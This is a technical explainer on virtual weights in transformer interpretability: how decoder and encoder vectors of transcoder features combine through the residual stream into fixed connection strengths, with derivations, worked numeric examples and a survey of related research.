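# Virtual weights between transcoder features: computing a fixed connection strength from decoder and encoder vectors

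## Transcoder features and the residual stream

A virtual weight is a fixed number for the strength of the connection between two components of a model that have no weight directly between them and communicate only through a shared running vector, the residual stream. Researchers compute virtual weights for the features of a transcoder, among other components. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate part of a language model, and each of its features is a unit that, in good cases, responds to something a person can recognize, such as Polish surnames. The virtual weight from feature A to a later feature B measures how strongly A, when active, pushes B directly through the residual stream, whatever the text. It is the dot product of the direction A writes (its decoder vector) and the direction B reads (its encoder vector).

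An experiment on a single prompt doesn't show how features interact on other inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imagine a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one input. English surnames might activate the later feature too, and on some inputs the Polish feature might fire without the later one firing. A weight is the same on all inputs, so Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat weights as the natural starting point for anyone who hopes to read a network like a computer program.

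### The residual stream

A transformer language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention comes first and moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, comes second: it is a small network with one hidden layer, and it works on each position separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. If x is the vector at one position when a layer begins, then

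x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers added. The stream itself does no computing, so whatever an early MLP writes is still there many layers later unless another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information this way.

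The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model's behaviour would not change. A useful measure of connection should also stay the same under such a rotation, and the dot product between two vectors does.

The order of the sublayers matters for later calculations. An MLP reads the stream after the attention heads in its own layer have written to it, so one round of attention comes between even neighbouring MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the Pythia models are an exception, because they run the two sublayers in parallel and the MLP reads the stream as it was before attention.

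### Why features and not neurons

The standard objection to connecting an MLP's neurons, which are its hidden units, is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, revisited in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If so, a weight between two neurons combines effects on unrelated concepts. The remedy is to learn a larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time, and to study those instead.

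In the autumn of 2026 several researchers challenged the objection. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (each neuron counted once for positive and once for negative activations) have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' contributions to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

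inneratom-ai (2026) pushed back in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for each of 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

The most direct evidence for transcoders comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which compares the features of 13 open-source transcoders with the underlying neurons. Some features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions, and in late layers these "neuron features" made up more than half of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. Transcoders did better than neurons on fine-grained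 concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature fired on its phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Features still seem to be useful units, but a connection between two neuron features seems more likely to reflect the original model than a connection between two features that another training run might not find.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress many features into few dimensions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Virtual weights connect units through the residual stream, so this compression would affect them whichever units one picks.

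### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. It takes the same input x and tries to produce the same output, using a much wider hidden layer with few active units:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector. For a single feature with encoder vector e, bias b and decoder vector d, the preactivation h is the dot product of e and x, plus b. The feature's activation z is h if h is positive and zero otherwise. The feature then adds z times d to the output.

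Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)

where the first term punishes a poor imitation, the second punishes activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

This example uses a three-dimensional residual stream, though real models use hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. Suppose a feature s in layer 1 has encoder vector (1, 0, 1), bias −1 and decoder vector (1, 2, 0), and the MLP input is (2, 1, 1). The preactivation is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2 and the feature writes 2 × (1, 2, 0) = (2, 4, 0). If no other feature is active and the output bias is zero, the stream moves from (2, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 1). If another text gives the input (0, 3, 0), the two vectors and the bias stay the same, but the preactivation is −1 and the feature writes nothing.

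Sparse autoencoders, the older and better-known method of finding features, have nearly the same architecture as transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input. They don't provide a fixed connection across an MLP, because a signal from an autoencoder feature before the MLP to one after it has to pass through the MLP's neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on the input. A transcoder makes a fixed connection possible by replacing the neurons. The only nonlinearity left in the MLP's part of the computation is the one each feature applies to its own preactivation.

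Transcoder features do not appear to be much less interpretable than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. With samples of that size, the difference means little.

### Cross-layer transcoders

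Per-layer transcoders tend to learn the same concept repeatedly, because each one has to reconstruct its own MLP's output without using the others' features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a signal that persists through the model can then appear as one feature with effects at many depths, instead of as several disconnected features in per-layer transcoders.

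The encoder works as before, once per layer. Writing z_k for the activations of all features that read at layer k, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) z_1 + W_dec(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

The sum's last term comes from the layer's own features. Keeping only that term gives a per-layer transcoder, so *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats per-layer transcoders as a degenerate case of the CLT.

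Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimize the sum of the squared reconstruction errors over layers and a penalty on activity. They use JumpReLU instead of ReLU, which leaves a preactivation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. They write the equations without biases, whereas *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) includes them. This choice doesn't affect the connection between two features, because a bias adds the same amount on every input.

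The extra decoder vectors make a CLT much larger. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Each feature that reads at the first layer has 16 decoder vectors, and the number falls by one per layer to a single vector at the last. In total, the CLT has about 8.9 million decoder vectors for about one million features.

### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Strictly speaking, features act on one another in this model, which reproduces the original only imperfectly. With the largest CLT for their 18-layer research model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the score. *Can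 Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports little loss from replacing only the late layers of an image model, but a clear decline from replacing all layers for all tokens.

Researchers can study a single prompt with a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization statistics that the original model produced on that prompt and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that its activations can then match the original's exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues caution that the two models may still produce the same activations through different mechanisms, and they test for this by perturbing features and comparing the effects.

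### What attention adds, and what stays fixed

Transcoders leave the attention heads as they are. A head does two separable things: it settles which positions to take information from, and it transforms what it takes. If x_q is the stream at position q, the head adds to position p the vector

sum over q of A_pq · W_OV x_q

The OV matrix W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and it is the same for every text. The numbers A_pq form the attention pattern, which sets how much position p takes from position q. The model computes this pattern from the residual stream for each text. Suppose the same vector is at position q in two texts, and A_pq is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The head's contribution from q to p has the same direction in both texts, but is one fifth as long in the second.

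Elhage and colleagues use this split by imagining running an attention-only model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and fixing them at those values in the second. The second run's output is then a linear function of the input tokens.

The normalization denominator also changes with the text. Before a sublayer reads the stream, the model usually divides the stream by this number, which it computes from the stream at that position. The equations above omit this step.

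A virtual weight is computed only from quantities that do not change with the prompt. In the table below, the source s is the earlier feature, which writes to the residual stream, and the target t is the later feature, which reads from it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Changes with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| x_ℓ | residual stream at one position, as the MLP of layer ℓ reads it | yes |
| ℓ_s, ℓ_t | layers at which s and t read | no |
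| e_t | encoder vector of t | no |
| d_s | decoder vector of s in a per-layer transcoder | no |
| d_s(ℓ) | decoder vector of s for the MLP output of layer ℓ, in a CLT | no |
| h_t | preactivation of t | yes |
| z_s | activation of s | yes |
| V_st | virtual weight from s to t | no |
| W_OV | OV matrix of an attention head | no |
| A_pq | attention from position p to position q | yes |

Notation varies between papers. Ameisen and colleagues write a for the activation. Dunefsky and colleagues use f for both of a feature's vectors and tell them apart with subscripts, while Draye and colleagues use f for the decoder vector and g for the encoder vector.

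## The origin of virtual weights in products between transformer layers

Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights in December 2021 as connections between whole layers. In their simplified picture, a layer reads the residual stream through a matrix of input weights, W_I, and writes to it through a matrix of output weights, W_O. The virtual weights from layer 1 to layer 2 are the product W_I² W_O¹, where the superscripts number the layers.

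### Multiplying output weights by input weights

Let u be the vector of activations inside layer 1, after its nonlinearity. The layer adds W_O¹ u to the stream. If r stands for everything else in the stream, layer 2 computes

W_I² (r + W_O¹ u) = W_I² r + (W_I² W_O¹) u

The last term is everything that layer 1 contributes directly to layer 2. The model never computes the product W_I² W_O¹, but it behaves as if a weight matrix with those values connected the two layers.

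The two layers don't have to be adjacent. If layer 9 reads from the stream, the outputs of layers 2 to 8 become part of r, and u is still multiplied by a fixed matrix, now W_I⁹ W_O¹. The layers in between may respond to layer 1's output, but they add their responses to the stream separately. One of them could even add the exact negative of W_O¹ u. Layer 9 would then receive nothing from layer 1 overall, but W_I⁹ W_O¹ would not change. A virtual weight describes one route between two components, and the effect along that route can differ a lot from the total effect.

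In the three-dimensional example, suppose layer 1 has two hidden units. One writes in the direction (1, 2, 0), like feature s above, and the other writes in the direction (0, 1, −1). Layer 2 has two units that read the directions (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Each entry of W_I² W_O¹ is a dot product of one reading direction and one writing direction:

| | writes (1, 2, 0) | writes (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
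| reads (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| reads (1, 0, 2) | 1 | −2 |

If the layer 1 units have activations 2 and 1, the layer adds (2, 4, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (2, 5, −1) to the stream. The unit that reads (0, 1, 1) receives 5 − 1 = 4 from this. Multiplying each activation by its weight in the table and adding the results gives the same answer without the stream, 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4.

This works only because the stream is linear. Suppose the model applied a ReLU to the stream between the two layers, and the first unit wrote (2, 4, 0) onto a stream that held (0, −3, 0). The ReLU would output (0, 0, 0) without the write and (2, 1, 0) with it, so the unit that reads (0, 1, 1) would gain 1 instead of 4. If the stream had held (0, −10, 0), that unit would have gained nothing. The strength of the connection would therefore depend on what every other component had written. Elhage and colleagues remark that a fully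 linear stream is very unusual, since even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to their stream or whenever a layer reads from it. Transformers do normalize the stream before each read, which rescales the contributions and must be handled separately.

The matrix form also shows why rotating the stream leaves these weights unchanged. If R is a rotation, we can replace every W_O by R W_O and every W_I by W_I Rᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes R. The product becomes W_I² Rᵀ R W_O¹, which equals W_I² W_O¹. For example, a quarter turn in the first two coordinates takes the writing direction (1, 2, 0) to (−2, 1, 0) and the reading direction (0, 1, 1) to (−1, 0, 1). The dot product is still 2, but it now comes entirely from the first coordinate instead of the second, so it would be a mistake to say that the two units communicate "through coordinate 2".

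An MLP's activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden layer would change what the MLP computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. When both layers are MLPs, each entry of W_I² W_O¹ therefore corresponds to a specific pair of neurons.

### Composition scores and virtual attention heads

Attention heads have no such units to label the rows and columns, and they read the stream in three ways. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it might take information from. The queries and keys set the attention pattern. The score for attending from position p to position q is x_pᵀ W_QK x_q, where W_QK is the transposed query matrix times the key matrix. The head then moves the values between positions according to this pattern. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through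 its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

For each case there is a fixed product of matrices, but it maps the residual stream to itself. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, that means about 590,000 entries, none of which has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues reduced each product to a single number. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 it is

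score = ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ · ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the superscripts now number the heads. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK², and the score for V-composition uses W_OV² instead. By default, they subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, they used the scores to find a working mechanism. The only strong composition seemed to be K-composition, in which several second-layer heads used the output of a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token. These second-layer heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The original diagram later turned out to contain an error from a bug in the team's matrix library. The corrected diagram still showed this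 connection but showed more composition elsewhere, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In V-composition, if head 1 moves information from position r to position q, and head 2 moves the result from q to p, the two together act like one head with attention pattern A² A¹ and OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The OV matrix of a virtual head is fixed, but its attention pattern changes with the text. GPT-2 small, with 144 heads in 12 layers, has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that can form virtual heads. In the two-layer model, removing the contribution of all virtual heads had little effect on performance, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that they matter more in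 larger models.

Composition scores proved hard to interpret in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had established which heads interact when the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Inhibition heads steer a later "mover" head away from John, so that it copies Mary. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

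Part of the difficulty may be that several heads can do the same job for several others, so no single pair of heads has to stand out. In a small model trained on an in-context learning task, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identified three previous-token heads in the first layer, each of which was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

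Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that the composition score gives most weight to the few directions that a matrix amplifies most, so two heads can score highly because those directions happen to line up. The score also changes substantially under common preprocessing of the weights. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores amplification and measures only the overlap between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace the other reads from. In a two-layer model, it identified the connections from both of the top two previous-token heads to the top induction head, while the composition score was high for only one.

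In GPT-2 small, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.885 over all pairs in which one head's output feeds another's queries. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation was −0.251. Selecting pairs that score high on either measure lowers the correlation by itself, so the drop probably overstates the disagreement. Still, many of the pairs that ranked high only on the composition score had little overlap.

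Merullo and colleagues instead used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A GPT-2 small head has 64 of these pieces. Splitting the matrices made the signal much clearer. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although one of the four inhibition heads showed no strong effect.

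The method failed to find such an outlier for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. Merullo and colleagues also couldn't calculate Q- and K-composition this way for models with rotary position embeddings, because these apply a position-dependent step between the query and key matrices, so W_QK is no longer a single fixed matrix.

### From matrices to single neurons

When each side of a composition score is a piece with one reading direction and one writing direction, the score depends on only two of those directions. If the earlier piece writes in the unit direction a and the later piece reads in the unit direction b, the score is |a · b|, the absolute value of the cosine between them. Dividing by the matrix norms cancels the pieces' strengths, and taking the absolute value removes the sign.

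A virtual weight between two neurons keeps both. Let w_out be the output weights of an earlier neuron and w_in the input weights of a later one. Their virtual weight is

V = w_in · w_out

The virtual weight V between a neuron in one MLP and a neuron in a later MLP is a single entry of W_I² W_O¹. When the earlier neuron's activation rises by 1, the later neuron's preactivation changes by V through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues mention this case in an appendix, along with extra terms for signals that attention carries between the two MLPs.

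The same reasoning gives fixed weights for other pairs. Below, W_E is the matrix of token embeddings, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

| From | To | Fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| input token | score of a next token | entry of W_U W_E |
| input token | MLP neuron | entry of W_I W_E |
| MLP neuron | later MLP neuron | entry of W_I² W_O¹ |
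| MLP neuron | score of a next token | entry of W_U W_O |
| attention head | later attention head | a whole matrix for each of Q-, K- and V-composition |

The weights from input tokens to next-token scores can only capture which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

Shone and Dunlap tested whether a direction means the same thing in different layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The dot product would be correct even if a direction's meaning changed between layers, but virtual weights between distant layers, such as 5 and 25, would then be difficult to interpret.

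Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which an earlier neuron has two virtual weights to each later neuron. The later neuron's activation is g(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where x is its input from the residual stream and g is the activation function. One virtual weight uses w_gate and the other uses w_in, and the effect of either depends on the current value of the other vector's dot product with x. A researcher who wants a single number has to choose one of the two vectors. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which breaks neurons' weight vectors into interpretable parts, uses w_gate for the input side because the gate's activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis.

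Even with ordinary neurons, contributions through virtual weights add up only as far as the preactivation. Suppose a ReLU neuron has bias −3 and two earlier neurons each contribute 2. Either contribution alone leaves it off, but together they give it an activation of 1. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are routes through the residual stream, and shows that the effect of changing one edge can depend on another edge into the same node. Virtual weights describe the edges, so they don't capture this dependence, which comes from the nonlinearities inside the nodes.

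### The obstacle inside the MLP

The trouble starts when a connection has to go through a node. Suppose a researcher has trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and wants the weight from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it. The earlier feature has activation z and decoder vector d. The later one has activation z′ and encoder vector e′. Write y for the MLP's activations. Dunefsky and colleagues start from a standard measure of how much the earlier feature contributes, its activation times a derivative:

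z · (∂z′/∂z) = z · (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

In a transcoder-based calculation only z would change with the text. Here ∂y/∂z changes as well. For an ordinary, ungated MLP, we can write out the derivative as a sum over its neurons j. As long as the later feature is active,

∂z′/∂z = sum over j of (e′ · w_out,j) × g′(h_j) × (w_in,j · d)

where h_j is the preactivation of neuron j and g′ is the slope of the activation function. The two dot products are fixed. The slope is not: for a ReLU, it is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

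Suppose the fixed parts multiply to 2 for neuron A and −3 for neuron B. The derivative is 2 when only A is on, −3 when only B is on, and −1 when both are on. When both are off, the earlier feature has no effect. So the Polish-surname feature from the earlier example could excite the later feature in one text and suppress it in another. Averaging over texts doesn't solve the problem. If only A is on in half the texts and only B in the other half, the average is −0.5, which is wrong for every text.

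This problem is much worse in real MLPs. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and Dunefsky and colleagues note that autoencoder features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so tracking every neuron that matters can be infeasible. The derivative also holds only for small changes, because a large enough increase in z can switch neurons on or off.

The dot product of d with a later reading direction is a valid virtual weight only for the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP. It leaves out what the MLP does with the feature, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

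A transcoder removes the sum over neurons because its hidden units are the features. The source feature applies its nonlinearity before writing to the residual stream, and the target feature applies its nonlinearity after summing its inputs. The calculation for two neurons therefore also works for two features, with the source's decoder vector replacing w_out and the target's encoder vector replacing w_in.

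## The weight between two features of per-layer transcoders

For a source feature s and a later target feature t, Dunefsky and colleagues show that s contributes z_s (d_s · e_t) to the preactivation of t at the same token position. Here z_s is the source's activation, which depends on the text, and d_s · e_t is the virtual weight. Only one step of the derivation is approximate.

### The derivation

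By definition, the target's preactivation is

h_t = e_t · x + b_t

where x is the residual stream as the MLP of layer ℓ_t reads it, and b_t is the target's bias. The stream is a running sum, so

x = embedding + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ_t) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ_t − 1)

The dot product of e_t with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each term in the sum adds its own amount to h_t. The embedding, for instance, contributes a fixed amount for each token. If m is the output of the MLP in the source feature's layer, that MLP contributes e_t · m.

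The approximation comes next. The transcoder reconstructs m as a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, and misses some part of it:

m = (sum over features j of z_j d_j) + b_dec + error

Taking the dot product with e_t gives

e_t · m = (sum over features j of z_j (d_j · e_t)) + e_t · b_dec + e_t · error

One term of the sum belongs to the source:

contribution of s to h_t = z_s (d_s · e_t) = z_s V_st

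Dunefsky and colleagues drop the error term because they assume the transcoder imitates the MLP well enough. The replacement model has no error term, so the formula is exact there except for normalization, which these equations again omit. In the original model, the error is a part of the MLP's effect on t that no feature accounts for. This effect depends on the error's direction as well as its size, so a small error that points along e_t can change h_t more than a large one at right angles to it.

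The attention outputs are separate terms in the sum. If an attention head reads something s wrote and passes it on, the result counts towards the head's contribution, not z_s V_st.

### The preactivation and the activation

In the running example, let the source be a second feature in layer 1, with decoder vector d_s = (2, 1, 0), and let the target be a feature in layer 3 with encoder vector e_t = (1, −1, 2). The virtual weight is

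V_st = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = 1

When the source has activation 1.5, it writes (3, 1.5, 0) to the stream and contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the target's preactivation. The dot product of (3, 1.5, 0) and (1, −1, 2) is also 1.5.

The effect on the target's activation can be smaller. Suppose the target has bias −2 and uses a ReLU. The table shows three texts on which the source has activation 1.5 but the rest of the stream differs.

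| Rest of the stream | h_t without s | h_t with s | Activation of t without and with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | 3 | 4.5 | 3 and 4.5 |
| (1, 2, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| (0, 2, 0) | −4 | −2.5 | 0 and 0 |

The source adds 1.5 to the preactivation in every row, but it raises the activation by 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the result as a contribution to the target's activation and assume that the target is active, so that they can ignore the ReLU. That assumption isn't quite enough, because the activation changes by the full contribution only if the target would be active with or without the source. In the second row, the target is active only because of the source. With a JumpReLU and a threshold of 1, the target would stay inactive in that row too.

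V excludes the target's bias b_t and e_t · b_dec, the constant contribution from the source layer's output bias, but both still add to the target's preactivation. If the target's bias were −7 instead of −2, the virtual weight would still be 1, but the source would not change the target's activation on any of these three texts.

A feature with a negative virtual weight to the target inhibits it. The layer 1 feature from the earlier example writes (1, 2, 0), and its dot product with e_t is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. When its activation is 2, it lowers the target's preactivation by 2. ReLU activations are never negative, so the contribution always has the same sign as V. A feature can't directly excite the target in one text and directly inhibit it in another, as an autoencoder feature separated from the target by an MLP could.

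The source must also be in an earlier layer than the target. A dot product computed for two features in the same layer would not describe a connection, because both features read the stream before either writes to it.

### What the fixed factor adds

The virtual weight V_st shows how strongly a source feature could drive the target across texts. Its attribution on a single text is z_s V_st, so a feature that is off contributes nothing to the target on that text, however large its virtual weight. Active features can also rank differently by contribution than by weight. A source with weight 0.5 and activation 6 contributes 3, twice as much as the source in the example.

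In blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. They allowed themselves to compute activations and attributions for a prompt and to look at any fixed weights, including those from tokens to features.

One such feature had an activation of 11.91 at one position in a hidden prompt. Two first-layer features contributed strongly at that position, and their largest weights from tokens were for variants of the semicolon. A seventh-layer feature also contributed, and the same two semicolon features were among its strongest fixed connections from the first layer. Attention had brought in information from earlier positions, where the researchers found a first-layer feature for years such as 1973, another for an opening bracket, and an unexplained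 seventh-layer feature. They looked up the unexplained feature's top virtual weights from the first layer and found that one source responds to pieces of Eastern European surnames, such as "kowski" and "chenko", and another to English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins.

Dunefsky and colleagues took the seventh-layer feature to be a general surname feature and guessed that the feature under study fires on semicolons inside citations, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The texts that activate it most confirmed this guess. The surname step is a real case of the Polish-surname question that motivated fixed weights. Attributions on a prompt with one surname would probably have revealed only one of the two sources. This is a single example, though, and they acknowledge that a few qualitative case studies are weaker evidence than a systematic test.

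Some papers use the name "virtual weight" for a different quantity. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it is the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation on one prompt. This derivative is the product of the source's decoder vector, a matrix J and the target's encoder vector. J describes how a small change in the residual stream after the source's layer reaches the target, with the attention patterns and normalization factors frozen at their values on that prompt. If only the residual stream lay between the two features, J would be the identity matrix and the product would be d_s · e_t. In general, J varies with the prompt, so this kind of virtual weight does too.

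### All pairs at once

The virtual weights between all features of two layers form a matrix:

V = W_enc(ℓ_t) W_dec(ℓ_s)

W_enc(ℓ_t) has one row per target, and W_dec(ℓ_s) has one column per source. If the layers have n_t and n_s features, V has n_t rows and n_s columns. In the running example, three sources and two targets give

| | writes (2, 1, 0) | writes (1, 2, 0) | writes (3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
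| reads (1, −1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| reads (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix V can be very large. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) train transcoders with 49,152 features per layer on image models whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. For one pair of layers, V would have about 2.4 billion entries, and a 12-layer model has 66 such pairs. The two matrices that produce V have only about 75 million entries in total, so it is usually better to store those and compute weights when needed. Computing all the weights from one earlier layer into one target feature takes a single matrix-vector multiplication.

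Because the features connect through the residual stream, the rank of V is at most d_model, the number of dimensions of the stream. The weights are therefore not independent. In the table, the third writing direction is the sum of the first two, so the third column is the sum of the first two columns, and this would hold for any target. Any four writing directions in three dimensions are linearly dependent, and 49,152 features in 768 dimensions have tens of thousands of such dependencies.

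One consequence is that certain wiring patterns are impossible. Suppose each of 49,152 sources should drive exactly one target with weight 1 and leave all the others alone. That would make V the identity matrix, whose rank is 49,152, and no vectors in 768 dimensions can produce it. How close can they get? For a square matrix of rank at most d, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least T²/d, where T is the sum of the diagonal entries. With n ones on the diagonal, the n² − n unwanted weights must therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least

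√[(n/d − 1)/(n − 1)]

For n = 49,152 and d = 768, this comes to about 0.036. The stray weights can each be small, but they can't all be zero. A real model may not need such an extreme pattern, and a low-rank pattern of connections would fit without any stray weights.

Small weights are therefore hard to interpret, and *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) treats a connection as meaningful only if it is an outlier. Its method, WeightLens, describes a target feature by the tokens that activate it. For each earlier layer, it computes the weights from all source features to the target and keeps those more than three standard deviations from the mean. The candidate tokens for the target are those already found for the remaining sources, plus any whose embeddings have unusually large direct weights to the target. Finally, the method runs the model on these candidates and discards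 any that fail to activate the target.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features respond to context instead of particular tokens, so fixed weights at a single position are unlikely to explain them. The percentages also reflect direct weights from tokens, so they don't measure the success of feature-to-feature weights alone.

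A large weight, which would appear in a circuit diagram as a strong excitatory connection, can also mean that the two features stand for the same concept. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the dot product this way in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. They wanted to start training multi-layer dictionaries from features of single-layer autoencoders without choosing the same concept several times. Starting from the earliest layer, they chose features and, for each one, crossed off the later features whose encoder vectors had the largest dot product with its decoder vector.

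Papers differ in how they lay out the matrices. Dunefsky and colleagues store encoder vectors as rows and decoder vectors as columns, Golimblevskaia and colleagues do the reverse, and Ding and colleagues store both as rows. Mixing up the layouts usually causes an error because the shapes don't match. But if both layers have the same number of features, V and its transpose have the same shape, so a program can swap sources and targets without warning.

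### Skip connections add fixed routes

In a skip transcoder, a linear map runs from the input straight to the output, alongside the features:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced this design and reports a better trade-off between interpretability and lost model performance. The idea is that part of an MLP's computation is roughly linear. McDougall and colleagues argue that if W_skip handles this part, the features can capture what is new or nonlinear. They released transcoders with and without skip connections for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

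A skip connection in a layer between the source and the target gives the source another route. The stream that this layer reads contains z_s d_s, so the skip connection writes z_s W_skip d_s, and the target receives

z_s (e_t · W_skip d_s)

The factor in brackets is fixed, like the virtual weight. Suppose the transcoder in layer 2 of the running example has a skip matrix that takes half of the first coordinate and adds it to the third. The matrix turns d_s = (2, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), whose dot product with e_t = (1, −1, 2) is 2. The direct route still has weight 1, so the total is 3. With activation 1.5, the source contributes 4.5, of which 3 comes through the skip connection.

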